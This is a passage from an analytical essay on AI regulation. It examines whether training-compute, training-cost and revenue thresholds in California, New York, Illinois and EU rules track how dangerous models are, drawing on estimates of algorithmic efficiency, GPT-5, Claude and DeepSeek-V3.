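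The leniency is deliberate: the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that those who modify a model should become providers only in exceptional circumstances, so that most developers can build on existing models without heavy regulation. Even when they do become providers, their duties are limited to the modification. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

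The three approaches give different answers about who should take on duties aimed at severe risks:

| Case | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^19 FLOP added to a base of 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No | No |
| 4 × 10^19 added to 2 × 10^26 | Original developer must plan for it | Model counts, but main duties require revenue above $500 million | No new provider |
| 10^25 added to 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No | Yes, modifier |
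| 4 × 10^25 added to 2 × 10^26 | Yes, modifier | Model counts, with the same revenue condition | No new provider (only a fifth) |
| The distilled student above | No | No | No |

All three are better at catching general improvements that take a lot of training than hazardous ones that take little. None would make a small modifier responsible for adding a modest amount of sensitive data or for weakening a model's safeguards. In Europe, the original provider of a model with systemic risk still has to assess and reduce those risks, and the guidelines imply that it should foresee the effects of smaller modifications. But the 70-billion-parameter base was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, so the law doesn't presume that it poses systemic risk.

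Unless a regulator can find out who is using sensitive data, the best opportunity to act is before a developer publishes a capable base model's parameters, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Chan and colleagues describe an early attempt to make fine-tuning a model for a chosen harmful task as difficult as training one from scratch. If that worked reliably, the compute used to train the base model would no longer help with the task, and an attacker would again have to pay for a large training run.

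## How the compute needed for a given capability falls

Even an attacker who had to train a model from scratch could do it more cheaply each year, because developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of performance with less compute. These gains in algorithmic efficiency mean that 10^26 FLOP produces a more capable model in 2026 than it did in 2023. A fixed compute threshold therefore comes to represent a higher level of capability than its drafters had in mind.

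Willison's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who says that changes to a model's design and more efficient ways of running it on the same chips "shift the curve" relating the size of a training run to the quality of the result. He adds that new chips have the same effect by making each operation cheaper. Cheaper operations matter for a threshold in dollars but not for one in FLOP.

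### Estimates of the rate

An online essay revised in February 2026, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, brings together three estimates that are close to one another:

- Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a set level of performance halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold improvement a year.
- Amodei guessed in 2025 that the rate was about 4× a year.
- Gundlach and colleagues estimated about 3× a year.

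The three estimates came from quite different methods. Epoch's researchers took a scaling formula like the one Hoffmann's team fitted and added the year of publication, so that parameters and data could count for more in later models. They left out gains made after pre-training. Gundlach's team started from the falling price of using models at a given level of performance, looked only at open models to remove the effect of competition on prices, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. Amodei was guessing, though he can see unpublished results. The agreement is encouraging, but the three weren't measuring quite the same thing, and none of them measured a hazardous capability.

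Another online analysis, *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*, estimates that with newer methods OpenAI would need about 170 times less compute to pre-train a model as good as GPT-3, its leading model of 2020. At 3× a year, that much progress takes 4.7 years, and at 6× it takes 2.9. According to the analysis, some of the efficiency gains might never have happened without the growth in compute, because researchers need a lot of compute to try out new methods.

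Some other estimates are higher, at about 6× a year. The rate may be as high as 16× to 60× a year for "catch-up", which means matching, by any method, an ability that another developer's model already has. Catch-up is plausibly faster than progress at the frontier because followers know the ability is achievable, can often read how it was achieved, and can train on the leader's outputs (distillation).

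The compute a capability will need in the future depends heavily on the assumed rate of decline. For a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today, the table shows how much compute it would need later if each rate held, and what the chips would cost at $2.74 per H100 hour.

| Improvement per year | After one year | After three years | Chip cost after three years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
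| 3× | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $7 million | 25 months |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $880,000 | 15 months |
| 16× | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^22 | $46,000 | 10 months |
| 60× | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 | $880 | 7 months |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that first appeared at California's threshold would drop below the European one in about two years, and a small company could afford to train a model with it after three. If the compute falls by a factor of six each year, a university laboratory could just about afford to do so after three years.

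The bottom row is hard to believe as a forecast. It implies that a model trained with 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP, enough for 2 billion parameters and about 39 billion tokens, would match one that cost $190 million to train three years earlier. Very fast catch-up is more credible over a few months, or when the follower can learn from a stronger model. In the second case, the compute was still needed, but someone else used it to train the stronger model.

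### Who gets a dangerous capability, and when

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that falling compute requirements help large developers just as much as small ones. (Heim also co-wrote the defence of compute thresholds discussed earlier.) The paper combines algorithmic efficiency and the price of hardware into a single quantity, the performance a developer gets for each dollar of training compute. When that rises, more people can afford a given level of performance, which the paper calls the access effect, and everyone can get better performance for the same money, which it calls the performance effect.

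Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. But progress isn't smooth. In image recognition it came as a series of separate inventions, so an average rate can be a poor guide to any particular year.

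A hypothetical example with three developers shows how the two effects work together. Each developer can afford the same amount of training compute every year, and capability X initially needs 10^26 FLOP.

| Developer's training compute | Can train a model with X, at 3× a year | At 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | Immediately | Immediately |
| 10^24 FLOP | After 4.2 years | After 2.6 years |
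| 10^22 FLOP | After 8.4 years | After 5.1 years |

By the time the smallest developer gets X, the largest can train a model that would have needed 10^30 FLOP at the start. It still has 10,000 times as much compute, and it has probably found several other new capabilities by then. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the biggest spenders to meet most new dangers first and everyone else to meet them later. They allow for exceptions among specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed in the same year.

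This is a fairly good reason for regulators to watch the largest developers. Watching them gives some notice that a danger is coming, and a few years to patch software, screen DNA orders or prepare vaccines, but it doesn't keep anyone from getting the capability eventually. A threshold meant to follow capability X would have to fall by a factor of three or six every year, while one meant to catch only the leading developers would have to rise as they spent more.

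The leaders' continuing advantage also offers only limited reassurance. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their better models for defence, for instance to detect cyber attacks by weaker ones, but that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat worse one. Performance may also reach a ceiling. Classifiers had passed 99 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits by the early 2000s, and after that more compute hardly helped. If a model can already give an attacker all the help that a certain attack requires, a better one is no more dangerous in that respect, and the gap between large and small developers no longer matters.

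The paper's conceptual model makes the strong assumptions that each developer's spending stays constant, everyone has the same methods, and people can use only models they have trained themselves. In reality, the leading developers have increased their spending faster than others and keep some of their methods secret, which lengthens the delays in the table. Publishing a model's parameters eliminates the delays, because anyone can then have the capability without training a model.

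The delay between a leading closed model and the first open-weight model to match it is therefore a useful test. Over six months, efficiency progress of 3× a year reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.7, and progress of 6× a year by 2.4. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute couldn't catch up that fast through ordinary efficiency gains. So if open-weight models match the leaders within months, their developers must either have budgets close to the leaders' or be learning from the leaders' models and methods. Either way, a regulator wouldn't get the years of notice that the table suggests.

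### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Pilz and colleagues write about developers with large budgets, but a legal threshold usually applies to individual models. The developer with the most compute doesn't always use all of it on one training run.

OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke this pattern and probably took less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. OpenAI hasn't published the figures, so the compute comparison is an outside estimate, though Epoch thinks it very likely.

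The explanation is reasoning training. Until about September 2024, most developers spent roughly a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on everything that came after. New methods then made it worthwhile to spend much more on the later stages. Epoch AI estimates that they let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold with no loss of performance, and illustrates this with rough costs:

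| | Pre-training | Later training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older methods | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| Reasoning methods | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

The tenfold figure is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks. If it is roughly right, one change of method saved about as much compute as two years of progress at 3× a year, and an estimate based on pre-training alone would not include any of this saving.

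According to Epoch, OpenAI lacked the time to apply the new methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5, which could have produced something better still. Reasoning training needs many experiments, which take longer on larger models, and a lot of carefully made practice problems. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, and Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding, so it chose the quicker option of improving a smaller model as much as it could.

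That suggests the drop was temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning training that starts at 1 per cent of pre-training compute will match it after eight months, and further growth will then substantially increase total training compute. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra without publishing its training compute, so outsiders can't check whether Epoch was right.

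GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year, a rate that would multiply it by more than fifty over the same period. Some of the largest models weren't very good for their size. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's compute but didn't clearly beat competitors' best models.

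All these figures cover only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute, including experiments, probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, according to projections that Epoch cites. GPT-5 is therefore strong evidence against the claim that the biggest training run produces the most capable model, but it fits quite well with the claim that the best-funded developers reach a given capability first.

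### Compute that the total leaves out

In its analysis with Google DeepMind staff, Epoch AI notes that pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when European lawmakers drafted the AI Act. Counting FLOP was then a reasonable way to estimate capability. If only pre-training had improved since then, regulators could have adjusted by revising the threshold periodically. The harder problem is that a FLOP can now add much more capability at one stage of training than at another, as o1's reasoning training suggested, and nobody has measured the difference well.

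*Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a speculative forum post, suggests that OpenAI built GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5.1 on the same pre-training run. If so, the three models' totals mostly count the same FLOP, and the big differences in ability come from what OpenAI did after that run.

A model's training compute total may leave out some of the relevant compute. During reinforcement learning, a developer often uses a separate "reward model" to judge the main model's attempts. Building one can mean generating and scoring millions of answers, and OpenAI researchers partly credited their reward models for a gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Epoch says that the usual compute metrics ignore this work. Synthetic data, which is training material written by other models, raises similar difficulties. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2, had models produce complete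 practice environments, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Other developers use models to filter data or to add worked steps to mathematics problems. A regulator could add up the operations used for all this work, but couldn't tell from the sum how much it improved the final model.

Inference compute is used later still, when the model runs, and the user often pays for it. A model can do better if it reasons for longer, makes several attempts or uses tools. For instance, without more training, Claude Code makes Anthropic's general model much better at programming by connecting it to outside tools, and OpenAI's o3 model scored considerably higher with tools than without them.

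The amounts of money can be small. The AI Security Institute allowed up to 100 million tokens for each of its simulated network attacks. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token it writes. At about two operations per parameter, 100 million tokens take

2 × 10^11 × 10^8 = 2 × 10^19 FLOP

An H100 working at the speed assumed for training would need about 14 hours, which costs $38. Real costs would be higher, because chips are usually less efficient when a model is writing one token after another, and the model also has to read what its tools send back. Even at ten times the price, someone who could never pay for a large training run could afford many attempts with a model that someone else had trained. A limit on training compute does not directly prevent this. The limit matters only because extra thinking time is more useful with a good model than with a poor one.

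Epoch still sees some use for compute metrics, since new capabilities will probably still appear among the developers that spend the most. But it worries that the compute that regulators count is becoming a smaller part of what makes a model capable. It suggests, among other things, regulating whole organisations instead of single models, which would avoid arguments over which FLOP belong to which training run.

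### Claude models below 10^26 FLOP

In early December 2026, Anthropic said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. The Chinese newswire 财联社 reported the statement in *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026).

If the laws and Anthropic count compute in the same way, the thresholds in California and New York would have missed some of the most capable models in the world. Anthropic's statement is better evidence than an outside estimate like the one for GPT-5, because Anthropic knows how much compute it used. But the statement as reported gives no total for any model and no accounting method, so it is unclear whether Anthropic counted compute used for reinforcement learning (which counts under California's law), for synthetic data, or for a larger model that taught a smaller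 one.

The claim is consistent with what Anthropic had said before. Willison (2025) reproduces a note by Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor whom Anthropic had contacted about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its leading model in early 2025. Anthropic told him that Sonnet wasn't a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. At $2 per chip-hour, $30 million pays for about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so Anthropic could have trained its next models with four times as much compute and still stayed under 10^26 FLOP.

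EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) gives a figure ten times higher, about 10^27 FLOP for leading models, without citing a source. The figure appears beside remarks by Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who was arguing against a lower threshold. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* seems to assume a similar amount, about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP of pre-training for a large 2026 model, but that is also a guess.

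Both figures could be right. The lower one covers only "most" Claude models, so one or two could have been much bigger. Other companies may also use more compute, or people may be counting different things. But if models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP compete with models trained with 10^27, a tenfold difference in compute isn't enough to tell which model is more capable. It would also suggest that some developers have much better methods than others, since efficiency gains of 3× a year take about two years to make up a tenfold gap.

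Training a Claude model with just under 10^26 FLOP would still cost nearly $190 million at $2.74 per chip-hour, and even a quarter of that is far more than a university or a criminal gang could afford. The disclosure weakens the idea that compute can rank leading models, or that 10^26 FLOP is the right threshold for identifying them. But it gives very little support to the idea that a small training run could have produced one. "Less than 10^26" may well mean more than 10^25, so the European threshold could still have covered the Claude models.

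Some people at the leading companies would rather measure loss. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the trend in the company's pre-training loss and proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on it. Each lab would promise not to pass a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

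Loss has a clear advantage over FLOP count when pre-training becomes more efficient. If a company finds a way to pre-train an equally good model with a third of the compute, the loss stays the same, so a limit on loss would still apply. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But he sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, and points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would therefore miss the kind of improvement that let GPT-5 overtake GPT-4.5.

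### Small models on cheap hardware

People who worry about small models often argue from efficiency rather than from sensitive data. Puri's *Small models, big threats*, mentioned earlier, is the most detailed attempt to put numbers on this. Puri collected benchmark scores for more than 5,000 open models from the Hugging Face leaderboard and averaged each model's results on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. He then looked at how large a model had to be to reach a certain average. For a score of 35 per cent, the size fell about tenfold in a year. (The best model on the leaderboard scored only 52 per cent, so 35 was a respectable result.)

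He also estimated the computing needed to run several kinds of harmful campaign, each based on a real case:

- fraudulent emails to about 1,000 employees of one company, modelled on a 2015 fraud that cost Ubiquiti Networks more than $46 million;
- around 65,000 divisive posts in two weeks, like those from a network of automated accounts during the Brexit debate;
- about 100,000 fake nude images, for use in blackmail;
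- live telephone calls in a cloned voice.

Puri measured how much work a graphics processor did to produce each piece of text, sound or imagery, and ran simulations with different model sizes and output lengths. To be cautious, he widened the resulting ranges tenfold in both directions. Even the upper estimate for each campaign was within the capacity of ten V100s, an older Nvidia chip. He thought someone could buy ten second-hand for thousands of dollars.

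Puri argues that lowering compute limits far enough to stop such campaigns would also stop a lot of ordinary work. One of his examples, a biology project that predicted the structures of 559 proteins, took 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP. Writing 65,000 posts of 100 tokens each with a 7-billion-parameter model takes less, about 9 × 10^16 FLOP by the usual rule. Puri overstates his case when he says that all five of his ordinary workloads need more compute than any of the campaigns. His own figure for a day of transcription at a call centre is at most 10^14 FLOP, about a thousandth of what the posts would take. But the protein project is enough to support his argument, and so is his example of training a product recommendation system, which takes 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP.

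Puri's results are weaker evidence about training compute than the title suggests, because he defines a low-compute model as one with fewer than 30 billion parameters and simulates running models, not training them. As with Hooker's comparisons, a small model can still have used a lot of training compute. Part of the tenfold fall in size could therefore come from developers training small models for longer, and the compute needed for the same score may have fallen by much less.

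Puri acknowledges that benchmark scores can also overstate what small models can do, because developers may tune models to do well on the tests. He also accepts that nobody has fully shown that models of this size could carry out the campaigns successfully. The best evidence he cites is about persuasion, where a model with 7 billion parameters was about as good at changing people's political views as many larger ones. A plausible explanation is that a short political message can only be so persuasive, which would leave a bigger model little room to improve.

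His campaigns are also mostly fraud, blackmail and propaganda, which do a great deal of damage but require only adequate text or pictures in large quantities. One mistake can ruin a long attack on a well-defended network, so small improvements in reliability matter much more there. The fall in the model size needed to reach a given score on general benchmarks doesn't show how quickly the ability to carry out such attacks is spreading.

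A more direct test would be whether small models can find the software flaws that frontier models found first. The result would depend heavily on how much help they got. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of which contains a serious flaw, and a small model spots the flaw nine times in ten when shown that function alone. If it also raises a false alarm for one in ten of the sound functions, a search of the whole program would produce about 1,000 warnings, at most one of them real. Somebody would have to check them all and then turn the flaw into a working attack. A small model that did the whole job without being told where to look would be much stronger evidence that the ability now takes little compute than one that spotted the flaw when shown the right function.

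## Training cost in money as a measure of danger

People often think of a training run in terms of its price rather than its FLOP count, and some lawmakers have included dollar amounts in their tests for which models to regulate. Cost is a worse measure of danger than compute. It has the same weaknesses and others, because the cost of the same training run depends on when it takes place, who owns the chips and which expenses are counted.

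### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

The best-known training cost is that of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek (2024) reported the figures below. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
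| Later training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek's reported hours are credible. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2.3 million hours at the H100 speed assumed earlier. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses its own formulas and gets about 2.5 million hours, but it puts the cost at $2.9 million, roughly half of DeepSeek's figure, because it assumes a lower price per operation.

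DeepSeek's rental price of $2 per chip-hour is also an assumption. The company trained V3 on what it calls "our cluster" of 2,048 chips, and $5.576 million is what renting them for the run would have cost, not a sum it reports paying. If, for illustration, each chip cost $30,000 and lasted four years, the cluster would cost about $61 million to buy. The training run occupied it for about 57 days, so the run's share of the purchase price would be about $2.4 million, before electricity and buildings. A company could honestly give the cost of the same run as $2.4 million, $5.6 million or $61 million.

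DeepSeek stated that its figure excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, which remove or change one part of a design to see how much it matters. The figure also omits wages and the cost of data, since it is only chip-hours multiplied by a price. V3 learned some of its reasoning from a model in DeepSeek's R1 series, and the 5,000 chip-hours of later training presumably don't include the work of developing that model.

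Even comparing only the cost of final runs can mislead. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100 hours and performed no better than V3. At $2 an hour, that is about $62 million, eleven times V3's cost.

Other developers publish less. The table of disclosed costs in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million H100 hours for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss but no price. It lists $530,000 for MiniMax-M1, another Chinese model, but that covers only three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 chips and leaves out nearly all the training that made the model capable.

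### What experiments cost

The most useful recent evidence on the missing expenses comes from two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those disclosures with estimates of what the companies' released models cost to train, and adds an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

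| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models they never released. If DeepSeek divided its spending similarly, the total compute cost of developing V3 would have been between $25 million and $58 million. That is a loose guess, because the percentages cover a company's whole output over a year rather than the development of one model.

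The percentages are uncertain too. About 40 per cent of MiniMax's estimated training spending is for a single video model, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. The percentages are also shares of spending rather than of FLOP. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

A company at the frontier has to pay for its failed experiments, so its full research budget is the better guide to what a new capability costs. A follower that already knows which methods work can skip many of those experiments, so Denain and Wu expected followers to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits the prediction and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to settle it. For judging how many groups could reproduce a dangerous model, the price of the final run is still closer to the right number.

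### Changing prices

Dollar figures also depend on what the developer pays for chips. Denain and Wu mostly assume between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour, and the same run costs twice as much at the higher price. Large customers get discounts, and governments can give researchers time on public supercomputers. Swiss public institutions trained a 70-billion-parameter model called Apertus, for which *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists about 6 million H200 hours but no price. Multiplying those hours by a market rental rate would reveal little about what the project paid.

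Over the long run, cheaper chips add to the savings from better methods. Suppose that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, and the price of an operation falls by 30 per cent a year. A capability that costs $100 million today would cost about $1.3 million after three years, compared with $3.7 million if only the methods improved. A fixed dollar threshold would then go out of date faster than a fixed FLOP threshold. Rising chip rents can reverse part of the fall in price, as they did in 2026.

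Among models with the same hazardous capability, a lower training cost means more danger, so ranking models by cost can put them in the wrong order. Suppose two models can both help someone start an epidemic, and one cost $190 million to train and the other $190,000. The cheaper one is more dangerous because far more people could afford to build another like it.

### Who can afford to build, and who can afford to comply

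Cost is a much better guide to which organisations can train a leading model than to how dangerous the model is. Epoch AI counts five companies at the frontier of AI compute in late 2025 and says that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Spending on that scale is also hard to hide, and *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that regulators can see who is building larger models by tracking the chips and energy those models need.

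Training cost also indicates which developers can afford to comply with regulation. If audits, reports and specialist staff cost $2 million a year, a company with revenue of $500 million would spend 0.4 per cent of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend 20 per cent. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that exempting smaller developers also appeals to anyone worried about competition.

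### From training cost to revenue

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, covered a newly trained model only if it exceeded the compute threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) explain in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that legislators added the cost condition because critics feared that cheaper compute would bring a growing number of ordinary models under the bill. Under the text published by AGORA, developers had to calculate the cost using average cloud prices at the start of training, so a company with its own data centre couldn't avoid the bill by quoting a low internal cost.

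A run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s costs $100 million at $1.44 per chip-hour. At any higher price, including the 2026 price, every run above the compute threshold costs more than $100 million, so the cost condition makes no difference. At 50 cents per chip-hour, the bill would have covered only runs above about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP. The cost condition would therefore have let developers train larger models outside the law as chips became cheaper, even though better methods were making each operation more productive. This makes sense if the rule is meant to cover the biggest spenders, but not if it is meant to cover dangerous models.

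New York's RAISE Act originally used cost as well. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 had a $100 million test for ordinary frontier models, according to the National Law Review. According to JD Supra, the test for distilled models was only $5 million, and a "large developer" had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. The $5 million test looks like an attempt to catch cheap copies, but it would have had little effect on small companies, because a start-up that distilled a frontier model for $6 million wouldn't have spent enough to count as a large developer.

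In March 2026, New York amended its frontier AI law to replace its definition of a large developer with California's revenue test (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) reports that the amendments also removed the cost test for individual models and stopped covering distilled models. Illinois chose the same revenue figure in SB 315, which its governor signed in July.

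| Law or proposal | Test in money | What happens below it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Training one model cost over $100 million | The model falls outside the bill |
| RAISE Act as first signed | Over $100 million for one model ($5 million if distilled), and over $100 million in total for the developer | The developer isn't a "large developer" |
| SB 53, SB 315 and the amended RAISE Act | Revenue over $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates | The developer has lighter duties |
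| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule | Over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | The developer falls outside the rule |

The lighter and heavier duties differ greatly. Under SB 53, every developer of a frontier model has to report critical safety incidents and publish a short report on each new model. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the short report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. None of these items requires an assessment of danger. Only developers above the revenue threshold have to publish a plan for catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. In Illinois, these developers will also have to pay for annual independent audits from 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial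 Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

Under a revenue test, a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but nothing to sell would have only the lighter duties, even if it trained the world's most dangerous model. A test based on research spending would subject it to the heavier ones.

Revenue is even less related to a model's abilities than training cost is, which suggests that revenue tests are about who can afford to comply. The history of SB 53 supports this. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million among changes made to address opponents' concerns, and mentions no new evidence about risk. It also describes the companies above the threshold as "better-resourced". Anthropic, which supported the bill, argued that smaller companies should not bear unnecessary burdens, but also that they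 were less likely to develop powerful models.

However, affordability can't be the whole explanation. A revenue test alone would cover every large supermarket chain, so these laws also need a compute test to identify frontier developers. Revenue is also weakly related to danger, because a company that earns a lot from AI probably has many users whom a failure could affect. Lawmakers are probably using compute to choose which models to cover and money to decide how much to ask of their developers. That approach is reasonable, but it doesn't show that cheaper models are safe.

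### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the company the main trigger for regulation. They compare AI developers to banks. A drug seldom becomes riskier because of something its manufacturer does after shipping it, but a bank's internal failure can suddenly make a safe financial product risky. The safety of a widely used AI system likewise depends on its developer's continuing work against new attacks.

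Some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its security. It might also own a capable agent that could use another of its models, a weaker one trained on sensitive pathogen data. A regulator who oversaw the whole company would be more likely to notice such a combination.

Regulating companies would also avoid arguments about which models the rules cover. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a risk plan for its frontier models, so Anthropic's plan could leave out a Claude model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have a developer regularly disclose major new capabilities in any of its models. They prefer to trigger regulation by spending rather than tested capability, because a company that took on legal duties whenever it found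 a dangerous ability would have a reason not to test for one.

A company could try to stay below a spending threshold by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and the split would be fairly obvious because only five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

The possibility of a dangerous small developer is harder to deal with. Trade associations that wanted SB 53 amended told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that it should focus on "model risk, not developer size". They cited the warning from Newsom's expert group that tests based on a developer's characteristics could miss companies such as DeepSeek. DeepSeek is a weak example, because training V3 took about a thirtieth of 10^26 FLOP, so California's compute test would have missed it whatever the company's revenue. A start-up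 that spent $190,000 training a biological model on sensitive data would be a stronger example, since none of the tests in the table would cover it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no "very good answer" for what to do if dangerous capabilities spread to developers well behind the frontier. If only a manageable number of smaller firms had them, separate rules could cover those firms. If too many did, they favour investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, and worry that strict controls on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty. They still think the largest developers would need their own rules, because the most advanced systems would keep creating new risks.

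State programmes are even harder to regulate by cost. A revenue test can't cover a weapons laboratory, which has no revenue, and SB 1047 applied only to nongovernmental developers, however much a government spent. Foreign governments would also be unlikely to obey a Californian law. Restricting their supply of chips may slow them more than any rule about money. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips, never money. But *Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes from V3's performance that even the most effective chip controls can't completely stop progress in the countries they target.

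## What evidence bears on the correlation

In principle, researchers could test whether compute tracks danger by measuring many models.

### What a direct test would need

To measure the correlation, researchers would need a consistent count of each model's training compute and a hazard score that is comparable across models. Their sample would also have to include small and specialised models, because a study of only large chatbots can't show whether a cheap biological model is more hazardous.

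Developers don't publish compute totals for some of the most important models, the closed frontier models of 2026. Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, but that gives only a ceiling. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that developers also often don't document how much training data they filtered. Without that information, a researcher can't tell whether a model does poorly at virology because it is small or because its developer removed virology from the training data.

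Companies and government institutes run hazard tests mostly on large general-purpose models. Most of these tests wouldn't work on a genome model, because it can't process written questions. The index of biological tools uses its own scale, and nobody can convert its ratings into chatbot test scores.

Uplift, meaning how much a model improves people's performance on a task, would be a fairer common measure. Researchers could give similar people the same task and different models, then compare how many succeed. But such trials are slow and expensive, so most of the available evidence comes from exam-style tests of the models.

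### Compute and general ability

The largest recent study of compute and performance leaves hazard out altogether. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They wanted to know how much of the difference in scores came from compute and how much from developers' private techniques, the "secret sauce". Their measure was MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and they fitted this equation:

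log-odds of score = constant + b × log10(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds of a score y, after a correction for lucky guesses, is ln(y / (1 − y)). The period effect captures progress that all developers share, the developer effect captures each developer's proprietary advantages, and the remainder is specific to each model. The estimate of b, the rise in log-odds for each tenfold increase in compute, was 0.79, so ten times as much compute would raise a model's score from 30 per cent to about 49 per cent if nothing else changed.

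Compute explained 32 per cent of the variation in scores, the developer effect explained 14 per cent, and the remainder accounted for 47 per cent. Among 122 models from ten major developers, compute's share rose to 45 per cent. If compute were the only predictor, a share of 32 per cent would correspond to a correlation of about 0.57, which is useful but far from decisive.

The sample probably makes compute look less informative than it is for models trained from scratch. About 770 of the models are versions of 211 base models, and the researchers generally gave each version the training compute of its base. Ten fine-tuned versions of one model can therefore have ten different scores but the same FLOP count, so compute can't explain the differences among them.

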